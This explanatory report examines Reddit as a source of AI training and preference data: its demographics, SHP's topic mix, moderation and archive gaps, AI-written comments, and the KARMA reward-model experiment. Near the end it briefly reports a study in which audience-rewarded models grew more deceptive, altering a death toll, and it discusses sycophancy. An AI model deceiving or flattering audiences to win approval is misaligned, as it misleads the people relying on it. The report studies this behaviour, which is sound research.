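None of these figures shows where Reddit's writers live or which languages they write in. Even if 59% of visitors are outside the United States, the share of comments from there could be different, and it is presumably much lower in an English-language subreddit about American law. Pew's surveys don't provide this information because they cover only the United States.

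### Readers who write and readers who don't

Commenting, like voting, is concentrated in a minority of users. Most people who read a discussion don't join it, and those who do vary widely in how much they write. Pew Research Center studied comments from three months of 2015 that named a candidate for president. Almost 100,000 people wrote more than 350,000 such comments. Six in ten wrote just one, while a quarter wrote three or more, which implies that this quarter wrote about three quarters of the comments. Of those who wrote three or more, 36% had at least one comment voted down, compared with 15% of all commenters, though they had also given voters more comments to vote on.

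Comment archives can't show how people who comment differ from those who don't. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, avoided this problem by recruiting people before it was clear who would comment. They advertised on Reddit for Americans willing to discuss politics, surveyed the volunteers, and randomly assigned 520 of them to six private subreddits of about 87 people each.

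For four weeks in June and July 2024, the researchers posted the same 20 political statements for all six groups to discuss, ten of them left-leaning and ten right-leaning. In two groups, participants earned $2 for each day they wrote at least one serious comment, up to $40. In two others, the researchers reminded everybody to stay civil and switched on Reddit's automatic moderation filters. The last two groups had neither. Participants also answered weekly questions about how they saw their group and its discussions, so the researchers could learn about people who never commented.

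In all, 331 people wrote 5,819 comments, and the most active wrote 114. The other 189 wrote none. Some of them had dropped out and ignored the weekly surveys too, so Oswald and colleagues compared the writers only with silent members who were still answering the surveys. These silent members were more likely to see the group as toxic, polarised, disrespectful and poorly informed. No demographic characteristic significantly predicted who stayed silent.

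Among people who wrote at least once, men wrote more, as did people with a strong interest in politics and people who said they often commented online. People also wrote more if they saw the discussion as toxic, saw the group as polarised and ignorant, or felt far from its opinions. A bad atmosphere seems to keep some people from starting, and Oswald and colleagues suggest that those who remain active are less sensitive to hostility. If that holds outside the experiment, a model that imitates Reddit comments learns from people who are less bothered by hostile arguments than the average reader. However, the experiment measured participation, and nobody trained a model on the results.

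Payment spread the writing more evenly across the group, but a large gap remained. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse*, Oswald describes the change as "not a huge one" and concludes that people's roles in online discussion are very stable. The reminders to be civil made no measurable difference, but there was little incivility to reduce. The comments were mild to begin with, averaging 0.11 on an automatic toxicity scale from 0 to 1.

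Votes may also affect who keeps writing. Participants whose earlier comments had received more upvotes than downvotes wrote more the next day. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and people who write popular comments may be keener to write anyway. But if upvotes do encourage people to write, voters influence a preference dataset both by picking the winner among existing comments and by helping to determine who writes the next ones.

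The participants weren't typical of Reddit users. Their average age was 43, most had a degree and most placed themselves left of centre. There were 251 men, 239 women and 30 non-binary people. Their comments in the experiment were longer and less toxic than their comments elsewhere on Reddit, perhaps because they knew that researchers were reading. People who avoid political arguments may be happy to comment on other subjects, such as baking, and Oswald and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to discussions of leisure or work.

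### Who wrote the archived comments?

Research datasets mostly contain older text, so recent visitors are a poor guide to the people who wrote it. The TL;DR dataset dates from 2017, and SHP has no posts from after 2022. Thelwall and Stuart downloaded the comments in the Pushshift archive up to February 2018. After removing deleted and empty comments, they had about 3.7 billion, or about two thirds of the comments in the version of the archive that Baumgartner and colleagues described in 2020. Pew's 2016 survey is closer in time to most of that text than its 2026 survey is.

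Thelwall and Stuart estimated the gender of these commenters from their account names. They split names such as "Mike33" at the first number or at a capital letter, and looked for a match among 4,772 first names that belonged to one gender at least 90% of the time in the 1990 US census. Most people on Reddit use an alias, so the method could classify only 4.9% of comments. The researchers counted at most one comment per account each month so that a few prolific accounts would not dominate. Of the 36 million comments that remained, 24.2% came from accounts with female names.

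This result may understate the share of women. From a similar analysis of YouTube, Thelwall and Stuart think the method overstates the presence of men by up to 3.5%. Women may also avoid names that identify them as women more often than men avoid male ones, which would make the true share of women higher still. The method can be checked against a 2011 survey, using numbers that Thelwall and Stuart report. Finlay asked users of the atheism subreddit for their age and gender, and 734 replied. Of those who stated a gender, 21% were women, compared with 22.1% according to the subreddit's account names. The close match is partly luck, because the survey was voluntary and the two sets of data cover different years, but it suggests that the name method isn't wildly wrong. Finlay also found that only 8% of the respondents were over 35 and that older people's posts tended to get more upvotes.

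The figure of two thirds male is thus too high for American visitors in 2026, but it may be about right, or even a little low, for the people who wrote most of the archive. The imbalance is smaller when measured in words than in comments, because men wrote more of the comments of ten words or fewer and women's comments were longer on average. Comment length affects imitation learning, which trains a model on every word, more than preference training, where each pair of comments counts once regardless of length.

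Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, found a very different gender balance. Of the about 403,000 people who had declared a gender, 50.9% were men. They searched posts and comments from 2016 to 2020 for Reddit's usual shorthand for gender and age, such as "F27" for a woman of 27, and kept cases where it appeared next to a word such as "I" or "my". They also searched for statements such as "I'm a Democrat". After removing bots and people who contradicted themselves, they had more than 850,000 declarations of age, gender or party.

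This near-even split doesn't show that men and women wrote equally often. People add the shorthand where it helps readers answer them, above all in requests for relationship advice, and rarely need it in questions about, for example, graphics cards. Cinus and colleagues found that disclosure varied between subreddits, and they note that people who declare themselves tend to be active in a narrower range of subreddits. If the estimate from account names is right and 24.2% of commenters were women, women must have declared their gender about three times as often as men to produce the even split. That is possible, because many of the declarations come from subreddits where women write a lot. The two estimates also cover only partly overlapping years, and the site was changing. The share of women among the archive's commenters was probably between the two estimates and, judging by Pew's 2016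 survey, nearer the lower one.

Political party is much harder to find in the archive. Only about 6,100 people declared one, and 54.5% of them were Democrats. People rarely mention their party registration unless they are arguing about politics, so this figure is little evidence of the opinions of people who write about other subjects.

### The people who set up subreddits

A subreddit's founder chooses its topic and usually writes its first rules and recruits its first members, so founders influence what other people write before anybody votes on it. For *How Founder Motivations, Goals, and Actions Influence Early Trajectories of Online Communities* (2024), Kairam and Foote surveyed people who had created a subreddit a week earlier, in March 2023. Of the 89% who stated their gender, 73% were men, 19% were women and 8% were non-binary or gave another answer. The median respondent was between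 25 and 34. The paper, whose first author worked at Reddit, describes this group as younger and more male than the site's users as a whole.

Of the 29,065 founders invited to take the survey, 951 gave usable responses (3.3%), so even a modest difference in men's and women's willingness to answer could have changed the result. Founders of new subreddits may also differ from moderators of large, established ones. For 57% of respondents, the new subreddit was the first they had moderated, and 28% thought its subject would interest only a handful of people. These communities are unlikely to supply much training data unless they grow. But the survey suggests that the gender gap was still quite wide among people who start communities, at a time when it was narrowing among visitors.

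### Single subreddits

A dataset draws on particular subreddits, and any of them can differ greatly from the site-wide average. In the 100 subreddits with the most comments that Thelwall and Stuart could classify, the share from accounts with female names ranged from 12.6% in subreddits about fantasy football and wrestling to 65.0% in AskWomen. Men were the majority in 97 of the 100. The female share was 16.0% in programming, 23.1% in explainlikeimfive, 29.6% in food and 53.2% in relationships.

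The last figure is relevant to the TL;DR posts that Stiennon and colleagues used, because most of them were about relationships. The people who wrote them may well have included as many women as men, even though men wrote most of Reddit's comments in those years. This is an inference, since Thelwall and Stuart counted comments and the TL;DR data consists of posts. A preference dataset built from programming questions would have had very different writers.

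There is even less evidence for SHP. Its subreddits include askbaking, legaladvice and changemyview, which are too small to appear among the 100. Researchers could try to estimate who writes there from the other subreddits where the same people are active. The best models that Cinus and colleagues tested work this way, using activity in subreddits about skincare or building a PC, for example, as a strong clue to gender. Their estimates of the share of men and women in a group of users were wrong by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 14 for age and 18 for party. If a model estimated that 40% of a subreddit's writers are women, the true share could therefore easily be 29% or 51%. Cinus and colleagues could test the models only on people who had declared their age, gender or party, so the error may be larger for everyone else.

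Missing information about education is a more serious problem. In 2026, American graduates used Reddit at three times the rate of Americans who had not gone beyond high school. Account names and "F27" tags don't show a writer's education, so neither method can detect whether graduates make up a larger or smaller share of the archive's writers than of Reddit's readers. They also don't show income or, for most writers, country.

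Voters are even harder to describe, because a score doesn't show who voted. Finding out whose preferences SHP's labels represent would require surveying a random sample of a subreddit's readers, writers and voters, and getting most of them to respond. None of these studies did this for any subreddit in SHP. Reddit has the voting records needed to draw such a sample, but when Thelwall and Stuart wrote in 2018, it didn't ask new users for their gender.

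## Which topics and communities fill the data, and what is missing?

Topics are easier to count than people, because every post in a dataset carries the name of its subreddit. The documentation that Stanford published with SHP lists the number of preference pairs from each of its 18 subreddits. Five of them (askengineers, askculinary, askbaking, changemyview and askacademia) supply 237,801 of the 385,563 pairs, or 62%. Grouped by subject, the whole dataset looks like this:

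| Subject | Subreddits | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking and baking | askculinary, askbaking | 98,014 | 25.4% |
| Engineering | askengineers | 62,888 | 16.3% |
| Arguments about opinions | changemyview | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| Academic life | askacademia | 35,253 | 9.1% |
| Fictional worlds | asksciencefiction | 32,945 | 8.5% |
| Natural science | askscience, askphysics | 23,552 | 6.1% |
| Law | legaladvice | 23,287 | 6.0% |
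| Philosophy, history, anthropology, social science | askphilosophy, askhistorians, askanthropology, asksocialscience | 22,555 | 5.8% |
| Simple explanations of anything | explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | 5.6% |
| Human and animal medicine | askdocs, askvet | 10,913 | 2.8% |
| Workplace problems | askhr | 9,331 | 2.4% |
| Cars | askcarguys | 3,503 | 0.9% |

A reward model trained on all of SHP gets nine times as many judgements about food as about medicine, and more about fictional worlds than about the law.

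The documentation mentions no target for these proportions. They depend heavily on how many replies a question attracts, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of replies. A post with 5 eligible replies has 10 possible pairs and a post with 20 has 190, before the timing rule discards some of them. Developers who follow the team's advice to use at most five pairs from each post should therefore also get a more even mix of subjects. Strict moderation probably reduces the number of pairs. The team collected posts from askhistorians in the same way as from askengineers, but got only 3,541 pairs from askhistorians.

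The team chose large subreddits that answer questions, which left out places where people mainly share news, pictures or jokes. Keeping only text posts excluded even more. Only a quarter of the almost 60 million posts from 2008 to 2012 studied in *Evolution of Reddit* (Singer, Flöck and colleagues, 2014) were text written on Reddit itself. The team searched outward from each subreddit's top 1,000 posts, so a question unlike any of those posts had little chance of being included. The filter for adult content presumably also removed some questions about sexual health.

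The rule against deleted accounts may remove personal questions more often than technical ones, because someone who has described a divorce or an illness has more reason to delete an account than someone who has asked about yeast. The effect could be large, since Medvedev and colleagues quote an estimate that about 25% of the comments in the archive came from accounts that no longer exist.

### What most of Reddit talks about

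SHP covers only 18 subreddits, a small part of the site. For January 2023 alone, the archive holds 253,577,506 comments from 336,949 subreddits, according to *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025). When Pew Research Center looked at three months of comments from 2015, the ten busiest subreddits included two about video games, two about sport and four general-interest ones such as funny and videos. News and worldnews came ninth and tenth. None of SHP's subreddits is devoted to games, sport or news.

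Votes were even more concentrated than posts. Singer and colleagues found that at the end of 2012, the 20 biggest subreddits received less than 40% of posts, while the top 20 attracted more than 70% of the votes on posts. The subreddits funny and pics had the most votes. These counts are old and the ranking has surely changed, but they show how much a dataset about engineering and baking differs from what Reddit's users voted on most.

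Politics is harder to leave out than sport because much of it is discussed in subreddits about other things. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, analysed 2.8 billion comments from 2016 to 2019. They trained a classifier to recognise political comments and corrected its estimates using 10,000 comments labelled by paid raters. About 49% of political talk took place in subreddits where less than a quarter of the comments were political. A developer who dropped every subreddit above that threshold would still keep about half of the political comments, although political conversations in the remaining subreddits were less toxic than in those dropped. Their definition of politics was broad and included school boards and neighbourhood watch schemes.

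Whether SHP's mix is a fault depends on what the developer wants. It is a very poor sample of what Reddit's users enjoy, but it is better suited to training a model to answer practical questions, for which jokes from the funny subreddit would be of little help. Still, the proportions come from Reddit's threads and the Stanford team's filters, and there is no reason to expect people to ask chatbots about cooking and baking more than four times as often as about law.

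### Comments that disappear

A comment can enter a dataset only if its text survives until somebody copies it. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) measured this loss for one contentious subject. Of 432,495 archived comments under relevant posts, 86,937 (20.1%) had lost their text. Moderators or Reddit itself had removed 72,148 of these, and users had deleted the other 14,789 themselves. Discussions of less contentious subjects presumably lose far less, so the figure can't be applied to the whole site.

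*Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023) reports that comment removals are most frequent in the first three days after posting. The study normally checked comments after a week. A recheck of 452,000 comments more than two months after posting showed that the one-week check had already caught 93% of the removals.

An archive that copies comments as soon as they appear can keep text that moderators later remove, but it may record scores before most people have voted. A collection made months later has more settled scores but lacks nearly all the removed text, some of which may have been popular. If a comment gains 50 upvotes on its first day and a moderator removes it on the second, those votes can't contribute to a preference pair in a later collection.

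Each subreddit's rules determine which kinds of disagreement moderators remove. Stanford's team chose well-moderated subreddits with policies against harassment and bigotry, so SHP should contain few replies that attack the person who asked. This makes the data more pleasant, but it gives a model few examples of abuse that voters rejected. The team advise against using SHP to make models less harmful because it lacks the toxic content that a model would need to learn from.

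Other rules remove polite replies. Moderators of askhistorians expect citations, so an expert who answers correctly from memory may have the answer removed before many people see it. On changemyview, every direct reply must challenge some part of the poster's view. SHP uses only direct replies, so its pairs from that subreddit mostly compare one objection with another. They can show which objection voters preferred, but rarely whether voters preferred an objection to a reply that agreed with the post.

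Researchers can read the written rules, but they have difficulty measuring what moderators actually remove. The archive marks a missing comment as removed or deleted, but without the text, a researcher can't tell whether it was an insult or an unwelcome opinion. None of these studies establishes which views moderators removed from SHP's subreddits.

Whole communities can be missing too. Moderators can make a subreddit private, and Reddit can ban it or restrict access by quarantining it. *Digital Gatekeepers* notes that its archive data exclude quarantined subreddits and may lack posts that Reddit flagged as spam. Members of a banned subreddit may keep posting elsewhere on Reddit, but under other communities' rules and with different users voting on their posts.

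All 18 of SHP's subreddits are in English, so the dataset contains no evidence about which answers people prefer in Hindi, Portuguese or Japanese. A reward model trained on SHP might apply English-speaking voters' taste for bluntness or informality to those languages, and the dataset couldn't reveal the mistake.

### Gaps in the Pushshift archive

The archive also lacks some records that were public when Baumgartner collected the data. *Caveat emptor, computational social science* (Gaffney and Matias, 2018) found these gaps because Reddit numbers posts and comments in sequence. Baumgartner's program requested every number in batches of 100. Reddit returns a stub for a deleted comment, so a number with no record in the archive means that the record is private, never existed or failed to reach the archive.

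Up to February 2016, researchers counted at most 943,755 missing comments (0.043% of the total) and 1,539,583 missing posts (0.65%). By June 2017, the number missing had grown to 35.8 million comments and 27.8 million posts, and about 1% of each month's material was missing. Up to ten million posts from Reddit's earliest years may also be missing, because the archive's first post is numbered 9,970,002.

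Medvedev and colleagues doubt that all of these gaps are real losses, because Reddit's own system may skip numbers and a fresh collection of the data had the same ones. At least some are, though. Gaffney and Matias gave Baumgartner 864,598 post numbers and 666,542 comment numbers to check, and 405,911 of the posts and 101,257 of the comments existed.

Baumgartner then filled the gaps he could in the data up to February 2016, but copies of the archive from other sources may still have those gaps. For the larger gaps after that date, Gaffney and Matias report only that he planned to double-check future data.

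A loss of 1% is much smaller than the 20% of comments that had lost their text in the India–Pakistan discussions, but it is spread unevenly across subreddits. In total, 78 subreddits were missing at least a fifth of their comments, and 1,755 were missing at least a fifth of their posts. Gaffney and Matias consider the risk to machine-learning research minimal as long as researchers make no claims about the population of Reddit users. A developer who calls a preference dataset representative is making such a claim and would have to check for gaps in the subreddits used.

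### Reddit as a filter for the rest of the web

Reddit's votes have also helped select training text from other websites. For GPT-2, its 2019 language model, OpenAI built a dataset called WebText from the text of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes.

Because OpenAI didn't release WebText, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined OpenWebText, a public reconstruction. About 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. Nine of the ten most common domains belonged to news organisations, led by the BBC and the *Guardian* with about 1.5% each. Reddit's users, who were young and mostly male at the time, did much to select the documents, but professional journalists wrote a large share of them.

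For GPT-3, OpenAI went further and trained a quality filter, a program that learned to tell "good" text from ordinary web pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description, using equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books as good text and a random sample of the web as ordinary text. The filter estimates the probability that a document is high quality. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, because they could link each school to census data about its area.

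Articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each difference was modest when the researchers held the others constant. The average score was one percentage point higher where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, home values were twice as high, or the school was four times as large. A school in a wholly rural county would score about 7 points lower than a similar one in a wholly urban county. Together, these characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

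Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, while using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Advice on Reddit often uses both words, so a filter trained partly on pages that Reddit users recommended may give lower scores to the advice they write themselves. Gururangan and colleagues didn't test this and caution that their findings may not apply to social media.

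The filter scored reliable and unreliable news sources about equally, so its scores had little to do with accuracy. However, only a third of its examples of good text came from pages linked on Reddit, so the higher scores for text from prosperous areas may come as much from Wikipedia and books. The study also measured only which articles the filter would score highly, without training a language model on the text it selected.

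### Reddit text in recent open datasets

WebText and the GPT-3 filter date from 2019 and 2020. To learn how much Reddit text developers use now, outsiders rely on the few who publish what is in their training data, and those developers have made very different choices.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model with a training stage called midtraining, which follows pretraining and uses a smaller amount of selected text. Of the 100 billion tokens in this stage, 5.9 billion come from "Reddit To Flashcards", a synthetic dataset of questions and answers that a language model wrote based on Reddit. The 101 million items used average about 58 tokens each, and the developers drew them from a pool of 21.6 billion tokens of such material. This rewriting can preserve facts and advice, but it probably loses the original posters' style, and a flashcard doesn't show which of two replies had more votes.

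*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), by contrast, is an 8-terabyte collection that accepts only text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. It includes discussions from GitHub, a site for sharing code, because comments there inherit the licence of the project they belong to. Reddit comments don't normally qualify, because users own what they write and, under the terms quoted in Stanford's documentation, the permission Reddit passes on to others is revocable and limited to copying and display.

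Reddit's share of a documented open dataset can therefore range from roughly nothing to about 6% of one training stage. Even an exact count of the named sources would miss Reddit discussions that other websites have copied or quoted. Old copies of the archive also remain in use. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) relies on one, but notes that the licensing is unclear.

### Posts and comments written by AI

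People very likely wrote SHP's replies, because its posts stop at the end of 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only on 30 November of that year. Authorship is less certain in later collections, so researchers check them with detectors, programs that estimate from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it.

For *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector of machine-written text on 9 million long comments from 51 subreddits, written between 2022 and 2024. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 99%. Most subreddits had little such text. The peaks were 8.5% in teenagers in February 2023, and 7.7% in malefashionadvice and 6.3% in askscience in July 2023. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the overall estimate. The teenagers figure is doubtful, because the detector was already flagging repetitive,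 unpunctuated comments there before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues attribute those comments to earlier text generators, but teenagers may have written some of them.

Detectors are less reliable on short comments. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found that the same detector couldn't reliably separate machine-written comments from human ones in their sample, which included much shorter texts, so they added a second detector. Between the period before ChatGPT and 2024–2025, the share of AI-written posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in 26 factual-advice subreddits, such as legaladvice, than in 90 hobby subreddits. They found no such difference in comments. Comparing the two groups of subreddits cancels out a detector's constant errors, but it would also miss any increase that was equal in both.

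More recent measurements also find a large gap between posts and replies. In *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (2026), Spero, of the detection company Pangram, reports that its browser extension flagged 11.6% of the Reddit posts its users saw as AI-written and classified 98.1% of replies as human. It flagged 4.4% of posts and replies combined. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that a rival company's extension flagged about 5% of the Reddit posts it scanned between July and October. Both companies sell detectors, and both samples depend on what their users read.

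The share of AI-written posts can be much higher in individual subreddits. *r/ADHD* (2026) checked 100 posts a year from a subreddit about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The detector flagged none from 2020 to 2023, 6 from 2024 and 21 from 2025, including 7 that seemed to mix human and AI writing. With only 100 posts, the true share for 2025 could be anywhere from 14% to 30%. Moderators have noticed the change too. In *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era* (2026), Boran describes interviews by Cornell researchers with 15 moderators of more than 100 subreddits, who complained of declining quality and disrupted social relations.

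Recent Reddit comments probably contain a larger share of human writing than a random sample of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. This figure isn't directly comparable to a rate for comments, because a long page has more room for a generated paragraph.

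For preference data, the replies matter most, because they are what the votes compare. If a share $a$ of replies is AI-written and pairs form at random, the share of pairs with at least one such reply is

$$1-(1-a)^2$$

With Spero's figures, $a$ is at most 0.019, so at most about 3.8% of pairs would be affected. Separately, at the rate Spero found for posts, more than one pair in ten would have an AI-written question as its prompt, even if people had written both answers.

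AI-written comments may also score higher than human ones more often than they score lower. La Cava and colleagues compared the two in 102 combinations of subreddit and month and found no consistent difference in 76. AI-written comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26, and ten of those 25 came from relationship_advice. The average difference there was equivalent to an AI-written comment outscoring a randomly chosen human one about 64% of the time, ignoring ties. These comments were usually longer and expressed more warmth and praise, and the comparison didn't account for differences in topic or in how well known the author was.

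Upvotes on such comments may still show what readers like, but a reward model trained on them would partly learn to reward the style of existing chatbots. The detectors also can't measure how many voters are people, because they analyse text and an automated account that only votes would produce none.

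## What happens to a model that is rewarded for what Reddit upvotes?

To find out what Reddit votes teach a chatbot, researchers have to train one using a reward model that predicts Reddit scores, then test it on something other than Reddit. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) did this with six language models. They wanted the models to get better at "reading the room", or sensing when a conversation calls for a joke, sympathy or a blunt answer, and they expected Reddit's votes to contain information about this.

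### How KARMA turns votes into a reward

Scott and Roberts took about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from the Pushshift archive, leaving out explicit, non-English and non-text content. The comments come from 14,000 communities, compared with 18 in SHP, so they presumably include far more jokes, quarrels and small talk.

KARMA doesn't use preference pairs. It labels a comment as rewarding if its score is at least 40% of the score of the comment it replies to:

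$$S_{\text{reply}} \geq 0.4 \times S_{\text{parent}}$$

Every other comment counts as non-rewarding. The rule is meant to adjust for community size, because a score of 40 is ordinary in a huge subreddit but remarkable in a small one. A reply to a comment with a score of 100 needs a score of 40 to count as rewarding. But the rule has odd effects when scores are low. If the parent's score is 2, the reply needs only 0.8, and since a new comment starts at 1, it passes even if nobody votes on it. If voters have pushed the parent down to −10, a reply passes at −4, although it got more downvotes than upvotes.

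Scott and Roberts don't describe a control for timing like SHP's, so the label partly reflects who answered first. It is also affected by herding and the other problems with using votes as labels.

They trained a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters to predict the labels. Its input included the post, the parent comment and some rival replies, but not the subreddit, the time or the author. It correctly labelled 70.8% of test comments it had not trained on. Given one rewarding and one non-rewarding comment, it scored the rewarding one higher about 75% of the time.

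The reward in the next stage was this model's estimate of the probability that a reply was rewarding. Scott and Roberts used it to train six language models by reinforcement learning on about 100,000 examples, in two conditions. In one, the models replied to ordinary chatbot conversations from UltraChat, a curated collection. In the other, they replied to Reddit threads. Both conditions used the same reward model, so comparing them should show what exposure to Reddit's text adds to the effect of its votes. The language models were two Falcon models (1 and 7 billion parameters), one LLaMA model (8 billion) and three Pythia models (70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion).

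### What changed in the six models

Scott and Roberts tested each model before and after training. This table counts how many of the six improved:

| Test | Trained on ordinary chats | Trained on Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising jokes (ColBERT) | 6 | 6 |
| Recognising positive or negative sentiment | 5 | 1 |
| Avoiding toxic language (RealToxicityPrompts) | 5 | 3 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 6 | 5 |
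| Avoiding sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes | 5 | 2 |
| Resisting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0 | 3 |
| Answering exam questions (MMLU) | 0 | 0 |

The gains in humour are consistent but tiny. The smaller Falcon model improved most, from 0.498 to 0.527 after training on Reddit threads, and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model gained 0.001. Half of the texts in this benchmark are jokes, so if the scores are accuracies, guessing would score about 0.5. The paper calls the improvements statistically significant, but none of the six models scored above 0.535 after training, which is too low to recognise jokes reliably.

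The fall in toxicity is more impressive, because a reward based on Reddit votes could be expected to encourage insults. After training on ordinary chats, toxicity scores fell by nearly half in the larger Falcon model (0.068 to 0.038) and by half in the largest Pythia model (0.078 to 0.039). After training on Reddit threads, scores rose in both Falcon models and in LLaMA. Scott and Roberts conclude that the danger comes mainly from exposing a model to Reddit's text, and that using the votes through a reward model is safer when the model being trained isn't also shown that text.

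The paper's tables only partly support this. Toxicity fell in all three Pythia models after training on Reddit threads, and in the two smaller ones it fell further than after training on ordinary chats. Reddit threads also reduced sycophancy more than ordinary chats did in both Falcon models. In the smaller one, the sycophancy score fell from 0.482 to 0.182 with Reddit threads and to 0.383 with ordinary chats. The Pythia models' scores started near zero and barely changed. LLaMA's score rose from 0.998 to 1.011 after training on ordinary chats, and the paper calls this a large increase although the difference is only 0.013.

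Whether the models improved on stereotyping depends on which score counts as best. The test compares the probability a model gives to a sentence containing a stereotype with the probability it gives to a similar sentence that contradicts the stereotype. The paper treats lower scores as better, but five of the six models had negative scores before training. If zero means no preference, those five already favored the sentences that contradict stereotypes, and most of the training moved them further from neutral. The smallest Pythia model's score fell from −0.192 to −2.070 after training on ordinary chats. Training on ordinary chats did not reduce racial bias, an exception that is not visible in the averages, and Scott and Roberts suspect that the reward model introduced some.

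### Did the votes make the models less truthful?

According to the paper's abstract, KARMA consistently reduced factuality "across all conditions". The TruthfulQA scores, where higher (less negative) is better, don't bear this out:

| Model | Before training | Trained on ordinary chats | Trained on Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
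| LLaMA 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

The scores fell in all six models trained on ordinary chats, but in only three of the six trained on Reddit threads. They rose in every Pythia model trained on Reddit threads. The abstract's claim does hold for MMLU, where all twelve scores fell, but by 0.03 at most. Even before training, the Pythia models' MMLU scores were below 0.25, the score expected from guessing among four options.

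The Pythia results are not evidence that training on Reddit threads made those models more truthful. After the training, the two smaller models had almost identical TruthfulQA scores (−5.435 and −5.436) and the same scores for stereotyping (−0.321) and sycophancy (0.003), although one has about fourteen times as many parameters as the other. The training may have damaged both models in the same way, so that they produced similar, meaningless text, or the tables may contain an error.

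The fall in TruthfulQA scores after training on ordinary chats is harder to dismiss, because it appears in all three model families. Scott and Roberts argue that the votes caused it. They point out that these models never trained on Reddit's text, and that MMLU scores hardly changed, so the models can't simply have forgotten what they knew. The argument is plausible, but the experiment didn't include the same models trained on the same chats with a reward unrelated to Reddit. Without that control, nobody can tell whether Reddit's votes or this kind of training in general lowered the scores. The TruthfulQA scores are also negative, so they can't be percentages of correct answers. If they reflect the probability a model assigns to certain reference answers, a change of style alone could lower them.

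The settings of the training give another reason for caution. Scott and Roberts set the penalty for straying from the original model at 0.5, ten times the value that Stiennon and colleagues used, and two rewards between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1. A model that maximised the penalised reward perfectly would therefore multiply the original odds between two responses by no more than

$$e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.4$$

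With the settings Stiennon and colleagues used, a reward gap of 1 gave a factor of about 485 million. The KARMA reward should have changed the models only mildly, so the largest swings in the results may come from unstable training rather than from anything the models learned about what Reddit's users like.

Still, other research suggests that training a model to please an audience can make it less truthful. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained models to win over audiences in simulated sales, elections and social media. The models became modestly more successful and much more deceptive, even when explicitly told to stay truthful. In one social media post, a model changed a news article's death toll from at least 78 to 80. These experiments rewarded success with an audience, not Reddit votes, so they support the general mechanism but not KARMA's particular numbers.

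Votes can also help when they aren't the only source of the reward. Wang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on votes from Stack Exchange and then on their company's own preference data. They used it for reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B, a language model from Alibaba. The final model scored 64.5 on the company's coding test, compared with 56.6 when the reward model was trained without the votes. Its creative writing score rose from 73.5 to 78.1, but its score on open-ended questions rose only from 70.3 to 71.4. KARMA differs from this work in almost every respect, including the site, the size of the models and the lack of later human comparisons, so the better result can't be attributed to any single difference.

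KARMA's largest model has 8 billion parameters, and the Pythia family dates from 2023. Frontier models in late 2026 are far more capable and go through many other kinds of training, which might reduce the effect of votes or interact with it. KARMA also didn't test political bias, so it can't show whether a reward based on votes changes a model's political opinions.

### Why knowing the subreddit can help or hurt

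Scott and Roberts built a second reward model that could also see the subreddit's name and the date and time of the comment. Its accuracy was 3–4% higher, but they report that it was worse for training the two models they tried it on. Training with the original reward model had reduced the smaller Falcon model's toxicity from 0.058 to 0.041, while training with the second raised it to 0.100. Sycophancy had fallen from 0.482 to 0.383 with the original reward model but rose to 0.593 with the second.

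The other model, Pythia 1B, did slightly worse on jokes and stereotyping than it had with the original reward model, but better on toxicity and sycophancy. Its toxicity score of −0.018 is the only negative score in the paper and may be a misprint. The evidence that a more accurate reward model can give worse training results therefore comes mostly from a single model with a billion parameters.

Even so, there is a good reason to expect it. Suppose the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ in community $c$ has two parts,

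$$r(x,y,c) = a(c) + b(x,y)$$

where $a(c)$ reflects how often comments in that community count as rewarding and $b(x,y)$ reflects how well the response suits the conversation. With comments from 14,000 communities, knowing $a(c)$ makes the labels easier to predict. But in reinforcement learning, all the possible responses to a prompt belong to the same community, so the difference between two of them is

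$$r(x,y_1,c) - r(x,y_2,c) = b(x,y_1) - b(x,y_2)$$

The community's part, $a(c)$, cancels out, so the extra accuracy doesn't help the language model. Relying on $a(c)$ does harm if the reward model learns less about $b(x,y)$ as a result. Scott and Roberts similarly explain their result as shortcut learning, in which the model relies on an easy clue that works on Reddit instead of learning what they wanted it to learn. Ordinary chats also have no subreddit or posting time, so this reward model had to score them without information it had learned to use.

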